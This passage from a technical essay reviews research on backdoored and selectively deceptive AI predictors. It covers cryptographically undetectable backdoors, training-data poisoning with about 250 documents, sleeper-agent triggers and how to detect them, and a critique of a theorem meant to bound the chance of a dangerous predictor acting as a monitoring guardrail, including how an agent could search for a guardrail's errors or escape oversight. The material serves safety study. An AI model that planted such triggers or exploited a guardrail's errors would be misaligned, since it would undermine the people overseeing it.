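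2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function, also from the class, that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share β of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees only one of the two functions but can read its complete description. Defense is possible because the trigger is random. Suppose each function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that returns yes only on the trigger and an altered function that returns yes only on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would return yes on one random input, and the input given to the defender would be an unrelated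 random one. The two cases would look the same, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on β and on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes above some temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives yes at 10 degrees and no at 20. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best success rate drops below 100 percent in proportion to β times the VC dimension, until it reaches the 50 percent of a blind guess.

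To check the function's answer on an input, the defender draws about 1/(5β) random inputs and uses the function's answers on them to predict what it should answer on the input being checked. A sample of that size usually misses all the altered inputs, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and β at one in a million, the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5 percent.

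A rarer trigger adds less to the log loss, but it also makes the altered function more unusual within its class, and so easier for this defense to catch once the trigger appears. Large networks get little protection from this, because their VC dimension can be in the billions. For a VC dimension of one billion, β must be below about one in 30 billion for the same proof to guarantee that the defense beats guessing.

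The method above can also take exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions, meaning a class for which an algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples in polynomial time. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions.

Defense is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a tree has 1,000 endpoints and its inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, an input reaches an endpoint 20 or more questions deep at most about 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose an attacker changes the answer on fewer than one input in a trillion, including a randomly chosen trigger. The trigger must then reach an endpoint at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one, since otherwise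 the two trees would disagree on more inputs than that. Because the trigger is random, it almost never goes that deep in the original, so it almost always does in the altered tree. The defender can therefore detect it by counting the questions and raising an alarm at 20.

This defense examines how the function reaches its answer, but checking for unusual activity doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that makes an exception for a single input, yet on random inputs each of its components receives every possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. Nothing inside the formula looks rare, so the check misses the exception, although writing the formula in a different but equivalent way makes it obvious.

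Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for general circuits, which can carry out any computation of limited size. The attacker begins with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker then builds an altered version using a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, and writes the opposite answer for the trigger directly into the circuit, so the two functions differ only on that input. Obfuscation scrambles both circuits so that nobody can efficiently read how they work. To tell whether the answer on the trigger is right, a defender would have to predict an answer that looks random without the key, and no efficient defender can do that noticeably better than by guessing.

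Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and stops when the signs of training disappear. The analogy is imperfect, they point out, because such a system's trigger would come from the network and the data instead of being chosen at random. A defense based on learning is also suspect if learning produced the problem. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic circuit, but quite plausible that a trained network would be hard to interpret in a looser sense. However, developers have the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks.

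### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The defender in that game at least receives the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the task can be impossible without it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check accuracy on its own data, but the company could have built the classifier so that slight changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantee approval.

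One of their constructions works on any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an input has a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help them make new ones.

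If a random query passes such a check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a predictor that gives the true answer a one-in-a-million probability on every signed query raises its average loss by at most about 4 · 10⁻³⁸ nats, which is too little for any measurement of loss to reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

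An inspector who could read the weights might notice the signature check. A second construction avoids this, but only for two simple kinds of model. The attacker runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and training data.

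Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is to add random noise to every input, which can destroy a delicate trigger if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Another way is to make the company prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose.

These results prove that selective deviation can be undetectable, but they rely on someone who plants the deviation and holds the key that triggers it. A predictor with its own goal would have no one to sign its queries. It would need a trigger that occurs naturally in its inputs, such as a date or a sign of deployment, and testers can at least try to imitate those.

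### Deviations planted through data

An attacker who can influence only the training data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who add examples labeled according to a secret rule about which inputs count as triggers. Training can install the rule only by learning it from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples could recover it by running the same training. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. This result doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which insert the rule through the random numbers or directly into the model.

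Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that both depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which are hard to get if the trigger is rare. If a predictor acquired a goal without an attacker, the defender would have no set of labeled examples to collect.

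Experiments with language models show that the other requirements are easy to meet. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed a few altered documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text.

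In other experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the model continued in English after a similar phrase. Networks can therefore learn a precise trigger from a tiny share of their data with little effect on their other behavior. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the altered documents. In all these experiments the data contained the deviation, so learning it lowered the training loss. Learning a goal that affected answers only outside the training data would not lower the loss in this way.

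In the best-known earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), models behaved normally when the prompt indicated one year and misbehaved when it indicated the next. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such backdoors survived the usual forms of safety training. Even adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

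Looking inside the network has worked better. A linear probe measures how far a model's internal activations point in one chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to fit the probes included neither the trigger nor the bad behavior.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing what to look for. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary computation and misses the hidden part. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts related in meaning to the trigger tend to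 rank high too, which gives an auditor clues about a trigger nobody has guessed.

They tried this with 518 groups of prompts on models with planted backdoors and on models that underperformed on purpose, cheated on coding tests or avoided political topics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor set off by intense devotion to Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40 for a reconstruction of the sleeper agent, compared with 0.17 for a random order. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained models to evade the method, they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

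The method depends on a clean model for comparison and on test prompts that come close to the trigger. If a hidden goal arose from training that all large models share, the public model might have it too. Since researchers planted most of these behaviors, the experiments don't show whether a goal that developed without an attacker would leave as clear a trace.

### A predictor that keeps learning

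The predictors discussed so far stop learning before anyone uses them. If a frozen predictor makes a confident error whenever the trigger appears, 1,000 appearances produce 1,000 errors. A predictor that receives the right answer after each appearance and updates on it can make far fewer.

The standard example is a Bayesian mixture of theories, which updates its weights after every observation. Suppose the true theory has a starting weight of w. The mixture includes that theory's predictions with weight w, so it gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the true theory gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most ln(1/w). By the chain rule, this limits the total excess loss over all predictions, however many there are:

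total excess loss ≤ ln(1/w)

Hutter calls this bound well known and crucial in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 69.3 nats, which averages to at most 0.00007 nats per prediction over a million predictions.

Suppose also that the true theory is deterministic. Each time the mixture gives the correct answer a one-in-a-million probability, it uses up 13.8 nats of its allowed loss, so it can make at most five such errors in total. Smaller errors can be more frequent. Hutter's bound limits the expected number of probability errors larger than 10 percentage points to about 6,900.

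The true theory doesn't have to be among the candidates, as long as one of them is a good approximation and has a reasonable weight. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives a short proof that, whatever process generates the data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any candidate by at most the logarithm of one over that candidate's weight.

But the mixture can make all of its allowed error in a single prediction. Suppose nearly all the weight is on a theory that has predicted everything correctly so far and now predicts that an action is harmless, while the true theory, with a weight of one in a million, predicts disaster. The mixture then gives disaster a probability of one in a million. After the disaster, the false theory's weight drops to zero and the mixture never makes that mistake again, but this correction comes too late if the disaster was irreversible.

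Hutter also bounds the total loss from acting on the mixture's predictions, assuming each loss lies between 0 and 1. If the world is deterministic and some action always avoids loss, the total is at most 2 · ln(1/w). For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 139 times the worst possible single loss. This bound is useful for a weather service over many years, but it offers no protection if the worst loss is extinction. He also assumes that actions don't influence later events. In their work on the imitator that asks for help, Cohen and colleagues point out that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, and that earlier guarantees covered only environments that restart.

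Updating also requires feedback. If a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. The answers to some questions arrive decades later or never.

The distinction between frozen and learning predictors is less clear for language models, because a model with fixed weights can still adapt to the text in its context. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe how training with log loss on sequences from many environments moves a network toward behaving like a Bayesian mixture within each sequence. They then consider how the mixture's guarantee changes if training stops slightly short. If the network's total excess loss over a sequence, relative to the mixture, is at most η, its total error in an environment to which the mixture assigns weight w can grow by order η/w. With η at 0.001 bits and w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is about 10²⁷, which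 is too large for the guarantee to be useful in that environment.

The proof constructs such a predictor. It starts from an opening stretch of text that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain to occur in one particular environment. After that opening, the predictor replaces its next N predictions with coin tosses, and it leaves all the others unchanged. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 coin tosses in a row add at most 0.001 bits to the expected loss under the mixture, even though every answer in that particular environment was certain.

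The same budget would allow 50 consecutive answers that each give the truth a probability of one in a million. The rare opening triggers these answers, and the predictor doesn't correct itself after the first error because its rule for those 50 predictions doesn't depend on what it has just seen. The additional error, averaged over environments according to their weights, is only of order η, so a benchmark that samples environments in the same proportions would barely detect it.

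## Would training produce a predictor that deviates selectively?

A predictor that answers correctly in training but misleads people after a trigger can have a nearly optimal loss. But in *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method would almost never produce one. The harms they consider require a predictor to make many errors that fit together. Such predictors should be rare among those with the same loss, and training should not favor them, because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The paper formalizes this argument in a theorem that puts an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor.

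LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The proof is only a few lines long, so the theorem's value depends almost entirely on whether those assumptions hold.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward a predictor could get for making its own predictions come true. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not depend on what happens when people use the answers, or on what anyone predicts or wants to happen. The predictor may still learn to forecast those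 consequences when someone asks about them.

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses a shuffle, which leaves the past unchanged and exchanges possible futures that are equally probable under the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if an update from one predictor to another is exactly as probable as the update between their shuffled counterparts. The Bayesian posterior is invariant in a similar sense, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data used to calculate it.

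Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a marker moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a right step equals the probability the predictor gives it, as long as that probability is between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the marker toward position 10 by favoring right steps below 10 and left steps above it. But if exchanging left and right in every future leaves the predictor unchanged, it must give a right step from position 5 the same probability as a left step from position −5. If it pushes the marker right from 5, it must also push it left from −5, away from 10, so it can't steer toward 10 from both positions.

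It could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many equally probable alternatives to a harm the query language can express. They don't analyze this.

The example also assumes more than LawZero requires. LawZero requires only the training process to be invariant, because a predictor with uneven errors fails the test and a newly initialized network almost certainly has uneven errors. If the random starting point also treats left and right alike, training is exactly as likely to produce a predictor that steers toward 10 as one that steers toward −10, but this symmetry doesn't make either outcome rare. LawZero's conclusion that this training "does not produce a schemer" therefore needs both consequence-invariance and an argument that schemers are rare to begin with.

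### Loss bands and the theorem

The theorem concerns a harm H that the designers have specified. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, subject to its own guardrail, would raise the posterior log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H has a 0.1 percent chance when the system never answers, and A_safe is 0.5, a predictor is dangerous if it raises that chance above about 0.165 percent.

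Bengio and colleagues then divide predictors into loss bands, each containing all the predictors whose training loss lies in one narrow interval. A band from 0.010 to 0.011 nats, for example, could contain a predictor with small errors on every query and another with huge errors on a few. Two quantities describe the dangerous predictors in these bands:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when networks are randomly initialized, before training.
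- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at step t to C_bad × R_shell. Write ν₀ for the distribution of predictors at initialization and ν_t for the distribution after t steps. Adding up the bands B gives

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ_B ν_t(B) · ν_t(dangerous | B)

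By the definition of C_bad, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad · ν₀(dangerous | B), which is at most C_bad · R_shell. The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to one, so the whole sum is at most C_bad · R_shell. The proof holds however training moves networks between bands.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialization, and training makes this share at most 1,000 times larger. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. This limit applies to each step separately, so a developer who chooses among 1,000 saved versions may have to multiply it by 1,000.

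The theorem requires only that a finite C_bad exists, which is a very weak condition. Suppose there are finitely many bands, and the smallest share of dangerous predictors in any band that has some is one in a trillion. No share can exceed one, so C_bad = 1 trillion works for every training process that starts there, including one that always produces a dangerous predictor. C_bad × R_shell is then at least one, so the theorem gives no useful bound. A useful bound requires evidence that C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell.

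### Ten thousand errors at once

To show how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe psychological damage to 100 healthy users, and causing it takes 100 harmful replies to each of them, all of which the guardrail must wrongly judge safe. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

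0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They warn that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern, however the errors are related.

Those connections can greatly change the result. Suppose instead that one predictor in 100 makes all 10,000 errors and the other 99 make none. Each error still occurs in 1 percent of predictors. The same error rate can therefore give an R_shell of 10^−20,000 or 0.01, depending on whether the errors have a common cause.

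A neural network uses the same weights for every query, so one defect can cause many errors. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a network ignores the part of the query that distinguishes releasing an answer from withholding it. It then reports the same probability of harm in both cases, and the guardrail, which acts on the difference, never blocks anything. This defect produces all 10,000 errors without a goal or plan to coordinate them. Training would correct it where releasing an answer greatly changes the probability of harm on common queries, but would do little to correct it where the risks are small or the queries are rare.

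A misunderstanding of a single word could also have wide effects. If a network learned to read "harm" as "harm that someone reports", it would understate every harm that goes unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, which shows that networks can change many answers at once. But those models were first trained to imitate human text, which the Scientist AI is designed to avoid, so the finding doesn't show that this predictor would do the same.

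*Safety from Honesty* replies that language and logic restrict such errors. A word's meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across the whole dataset, and a wrong reading should fit less well than the right one. If errors remain, only those that line up with H are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading would make a predictor dangerous, but they expect it to be rare within a band and training not to favor it.

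These constraints penalize an isolated false answer because it conflicts with the answers to related queries. They are weaker against a false assumption that a network applies consistently. For example, a network that assigns low probability to a toxic compound being toxic would also assign low probability to the resulting poisonings and deaths. Its answers would still conflict with evidence of toxicity, but this would raise the loss only in proportion to the weight of the queries involved.

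### Rare patterns that training does find

Rarity at initialization is also a poor guide to what training will produce. For example, 10,000 rare yes-or-no queries might add almost nothing to the loss. If networks in a band answered each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, the share that answered all of them correctly would be 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. If rarity at initialization were a good guide, we would expect training never to produce such a network.

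But networks often do well on queries that weren't in their training data, and developers rely on this. A network that learns how acids react can use that knowledge to answer thousands of chemistry questions. Training can therefore make a coordinated pattern of answers vastly more common, even when the objective gives almost no weight to the queries where the pattern appears.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training for accuracy indirectly favors correct answers to rare queries, because these follow from the same facts as correct answers to common ones. They also argue that nothing in the data or the objective identifies the predictors that would cause H, so training could concentrate on those predictors only if the information available to the optimizer revealed by accident which ones they are.

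This is a good reason to expect training to favor the correct pattern over any particular harmful one. It is less reassuring about patterns that arise as side effects of learning. For instance, a network may learn to ignore whether an answer is released because that shortcut works well on most queries, and this can happen without training selecting for danger. The size of C_bad thus depends on which shortcuts training favors and how many of them are dangerous, and we can't determine either by counting possible error patterns.

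### The exponent in Appendix B

Appendix B tries to derive the rarity of dangerous predictors from geometry. For a loss band B, it limits their share after t training steps to

exp[K_B(t) + K_μ + ln N_H − d_B · Ψ_B]

The band's dimension, d_B, is roughly the number of possible queries, and Ψ_B measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer as the dimension grows. Their product is the exponent that makes the bound small. The other terms make the bound larger. N_H counts the different patterns of errors that could each cause the harm. K_μ accounts for any tendency of random initialization to favor dangerous predictors, compared with an even spread over the band. K_B(t) accounts for what training can add through gradients and other quantities available to the optimizer, if these happen to be related to danger.

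In the simplest case, we can picture a predictor as a point with one coordinate for its error on each query. If the loss is the squared distance from the posterior, all predictors with the same loss lie on a sphere. A random point on a sphere with very many dimensions has its squared error spread almost evenly over the coordinates. The harm requires errors in m_H independent directions, which Bengio and colleagues call the coordination dimension. On average, a share m_H/d_B of the squared error falls in those directions. The probability that this share reaches some higher value v is at most

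exp[−(d_B/2) · kl(v‖m_H/d_B)]

Here kl is the two-outcome divergence from Pinsker's inequality. The example has a million dimensions and a harm that requires 10,000 coordinated errors, so the average share is 1 percent. The result depends on how much of a predictor's error must go toward the harm before the predictor becomes dangerous. The last column assumes that the three correction terms total 10,000 nats, or one nat per coordinated error.

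| Share of squared error needed for danger (v) | Exponent (nats) | Bound without corrections | Bound with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,957 | 10^−850 | no limit |
| 5% | 20,646 | 10^−8,966 | 10^−4,623 |
| 50% | 807,232 | about 10^−350,600 | about 10^−346,200 |

Bengio and colleagues' argument is strong only if a dangerous predictor must devote far more than the average share of its error to the harm. They expect K_B(t) and ln N_H to grow with m_H, not with the much larger d_B, so the exponent should easily exceed them. It doesn't in the first row, where danger requires only twice the average share. When danger requires only a fixed multiple of that share, the exponent also grows with m_H, and a larger band dimension hardly helps.

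That seems plausible at a low loss, where the predictor's total error is small and causing harm would use most of it. At a high loss, the total error may be so large that an average share of it is enough to cause harm.

Counting queries also overestimates how freely a network's answers can vary. A network with a trillion weights can change its answers in at most a trillion independent directions, even if there are 10⁴⁷ possible queries. That is still a very large dimension, but the answers to different queries depend on one another in ways the simple sphere leaves out.

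### Errors that barely change the loss

The sphere also fails when some queries have much less weight than others. With a squared loss, an error on a query weighted one in a billion adds only a millionth as much to the loss as the same error on a query weighted one in a thousand. For the same increase in loss, the error on the rarer query can be 1,000 times as large, such as 50 percentage points instead of 0.05. A loss band therefore stretches much farther in the directions of rare queries. If predictors are spread evenly over the band, their largest errors will typically be on the rarest queries.

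Bengio and colleagues concede in Appendix B that the exponent "can collapse" if the errors needed for harm lie along flat directions, in which the loss changes little and the band has much of its volume. The favorable case requires the objective to penalize those errors substantially, but a minimum weight for safety-relevant queries as a group doesn't guarantee that.

Large errors on rare queries make a predictor dangerous only if they understate the harm. If a predictor overstates a harm, the guardrail blocks more. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that 10,000 of them all understate the harm is again about 10^−3,010. Flat directions therefore allow large errors but don't make them all understate the harm, though a shared cause, such as a misunderstood word, can.

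### Accurate networks before training

Another difficulty with R_shell is that a randomly initialized network is almost never accurate. Suppose a low loss requires a network to answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions correctly, and a random network is equally likely to be confidently right or confidently wrong on each. The chance that it gets them all right is 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301. A useful predictor has to answer far more than 1,000 questions correctly, so nobody will ever draw one from the initial distribution by chance.

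The theorem assumes that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at initialization. This usually holds, technically, if the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, because every setting of the weights is then possible. It may fail if the initial weights come from a limited range and training moves them outside it. Even when the assumption holds, R_shell in a low-loss band is the ratio of two probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. C_bad then compares trained networks with equally accurate random networks, and nobody has observed a random network that accurate.

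Random networks are very rarely accurate, but the fraction of accurate ones with something like a goal can still have a definite value. It depends on how random networks would become accurate by luck. The most common way is probably the one that leaves the weights most free to vary. If that is a collection of separate rules of thumb, few accurate networks may have anything like a goal, but many might if it is a compact general-purpose planner.

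Commenters on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether accurate predictors would be planners. One objected that the post's examples all assume an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. A reply, paraphrasing the post, said that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than systems built from rules of thumb. If that is right, fitting a model to data could produce a planner even if developers didn't start with one. But a planner inside the network wouldn't by itself make the network dangerous, since it might plan only to make predictions more accurate.

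Bengio and colleagues suggest that initialization could reduce the danger. If a new network's reports start near 50 percent, it will rarely report the low probabilities that let a harmful action through, which would help a guardrail with a fixed threshold. But their own guardrail compares two reports, and two reports of 50 percent differ by zero, so it would release every answer. The untrained network would do little damage only because its answers are so uninformative.

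### Harms that need only one error

The estimate of 10^−20,000 assumes a harm that requires 10,000 errors. At the same 1 percent per error, the share is one in a million for a harm that requires three errors and one in 100 for a harm that requires only one. The theorem still holds for such harms, but R_shell is too large for the result to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues exclude single-error harms from their argument.

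It is not always clear whether a harm would require many coordinated errors or only one. One of their examples is an escape from human oversight, which could involve copying the system's weights to an external server. They expect this to require a coordinated pattern of false safety judgments. But if another AI system proposes the copying as one action, a single wrong approval might be enough.

Their argument also covers harms that require very large errors rather than many errors. But a large error adds little to the training loss if the query is rare, so a predictor with such an error could fall in the same range of training loss as predictors that are slightly wrong about everything.

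A guardrail is more likely to fail when the agent it monitors can try repeatedly. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, and its errors on different proposals are independent. If the agent makes 10,000 different harmful proposals, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63 percent. The predictor doesn't need a hidden goal for this to happen, because the agent searches for the error.

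LawZero's announcement excludes honest one-off mistakes and larger agentic systems from the safety case, and Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries. These exclusions are reasonable for an argument about whether a predictor will develop goals of its own. But the announcement also recommends the Scientist AI for monitoring frontier AI systems and blocking their harmful actions. In that use, one missed action could matter a great deal, and the theorem doesn't limit the chance of missing it.

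### The fallback in the limit

Appendix A gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As compute grows without limit, the predictor approaches the posterior on the queries that arise in use, so the guarded predictor approaches the guarded posterior, and its added risk approaches the posterior's. If the posterior's added risk over the whole deployment is at most A_safe, the system is safe in the limit.

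This argument doesn't use loss bands or random initialization, so most of the objections above don't apply to it. It assumes that the predictor converges and that the guardrail works well enough when the posterior supplies its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption doesn't follow from the guardrail's rule for single answers, because many small permitted risks can add up.

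A guardrail built on an accurate predictor can still make wrong decisions, because a tiny prediction error can reverse a decision near the threshold. As the errors shrink, fewer cases are close enough to be reversed, but the decision on a case exactly at the threshold can keep switching however accurate the predictor becomes.

A result about unlimited compute also doesn't establish when it is safe to stop training, which Theorem 5.26 was meant to do.

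### How the assumptions could be tested

Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could refute their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would initialize many networks and train many predictors independently, recording the losses in both groups. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where trained predictors cluster. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim.

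Failing to find a dangerous predictor would prove much less. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, 300 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the probability of producing one, and only if the researchers could recognize one. A predictor with a rare trigger might pass their tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches can refute a small R_shell but can't certify it. Certifying it would require a structural argument or a reliable way to sample from each band. They suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, and adding random noise to training to explore the networks in a band.

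Finding dangerous predictors among trained networks would also not show whether they were common in their band from the start or became common through training. To test the second possibility, Appendix B proposes comparing networks with nearly equal losses to see whether gradients, curvature or optimizer state predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. If they do, K_B(t) could be large. Adding controlled noise during training might then reduce the concentration, though Bengio and colleagues say the effect of noise on C_bad still needs study.

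A more direct test would check whether errors occur together. Researchers could train several hundred small predictors to about the same loss, on an artificial world where they can calculate every correct probability, and record which risks each predictor understates. If predictors that understate one risk are no more likely than the others to understate another, the estimate of 10^−20,000 would be more credible. If a few predictors account for most of the errors, R_shell could be many orders of magnitude larger. This small experiment could show whether the independence assumption fails in a simple case, though it couldn't establish how a much larger predictor would behave.

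## How can anyone tell how close a predictor is to optimal?

An experiment like that needs an artificial world because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities in the real one. Developers can measure a language model's average loss on fresh text, but that loss is the sum of the irreducible loss E and the excess loss ε, and the measurement doesn't separate them. A loss of 2 nats per token could be 1.99 nats of irreducible loss and 0.01 of excess, or 1.5 and 0.5.

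We could work out E for the weather forecasters because the same barometer readings recurred, so counting the rainy days for each reading gave the correct chances of rain. But a 500-word passage has usually occurred only once in everything people have written, so we can observe only one next word and can't count frequencies.

### Better predictors give only a lower bound

No predictor's expected loss is below E, so if another predictor has a lower expected loss, the difference is a lower bound on ε. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the losses of 77 public model checkpoints on the same recent web text, so they can be compared in this way. If one model's loss is 0.68 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English) and another's is 0.64, the first model's excess is at least 0.04 bits, or about 0.03 nats, per byte.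 The comparison doesn't tell us how far the second model is from the optimum.

An upper bound on ε requires a lower bound on E, and without further assumptions the only lower bound is zero. The whole loss could therefore be excess. If that loss is 2 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the average shift.

A calibrated model's loss matches its entropy, which is the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct, even if the model is far from optimal. Forecaster C, for example, said 50 percent every day, and it rained on half of the days. C's entropy and loss were both 0.693 nats, although 0.193 of that loss was excess. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that loss and entropy nearly matched for three of four models given long stretches of text, so this result doesn't show that those models are close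 to optimal. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues corrected the calibration of 45 published model checkpoints, the loss fell by less than 0.34 percent. Most of any substantial excess in those checkpoints must therefore come from failing to use information in the text, and a calibration test can't detect that failure.

### Guessing and betting on English

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to read a passage and guess the next character until they got it right. From the number of guesses he estimated that English carries about 1 bit of information per character. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the figure would be 4.75 bits.

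Shannon's method gives an upper and a lower bound on E. The upper bound comes from replacing each character with the number of guesses it took. A second person who guessed in exactly the same order could recover the text from those numbers, so the text can't contain more information than they do. The bound holds however badly the two people guess.

The lower bound is valid only if the guesser always tries characters from most to least probable. If someone guesses characters at random on a perfectly predictable text, every number of guesses from 1 to 27 is equally common, and Shannon's formula gives a lower bound of 4.75 bits even though the true entropy is zero. People guess English well but not perfectly, so the experiment can't guarantee the lower bound, which is the one needed to limit ε.

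In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next symbol instead of guessing it. Suppose a bettor divides all their money among the 27 symbols, and the bank pays 27 times the stake on the symbol that comes next. A bettor who put a share q on that symbol now has 27q times as much money. The logarithm of the factor by which their money grows over n characters is therefore n · ln 27 minus their total log loss, so the loss can be calculated from the final sum. If the money typically grows 13.5-fold per character, the loss is 1 bit per character. According to Scheibner and colleagues, betting gives tighter bounds than guessing, but a bettor's expected loss can never be below E, so betting gives only an upper bound on E.

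### Language models as measuring instruments

If a predictor assigns probability Q to the next symbol, a computer can store that symbol in about −log₂ Q bits. A language model's loss is therefore the length of the text after compression, and every compression program gives an upper bound on E.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. They say the figure depends on the model and is not a direct measurement of the text's entropy.

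The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, affects any figure given per token. A text with 1 bit of entropy per character has 2.1 nats per token if tokens average three characters, and 3.3 nats if they average 4.79, as they do for the model OLMo 2 on web pages. Estimates from models with different tokenizers are comparable only after they are converted to per-character or per-byte figures.

E also depends on the kind of text. In both studies, poetry had a higher loss per token or character than ordinary prose, and Zhong and colleagues found the lowest losses in children's stories. But Scheibner and colleagues point out that such differences could come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data. The higher loss on poetry could therefore reflect a higher E or a higher ε.

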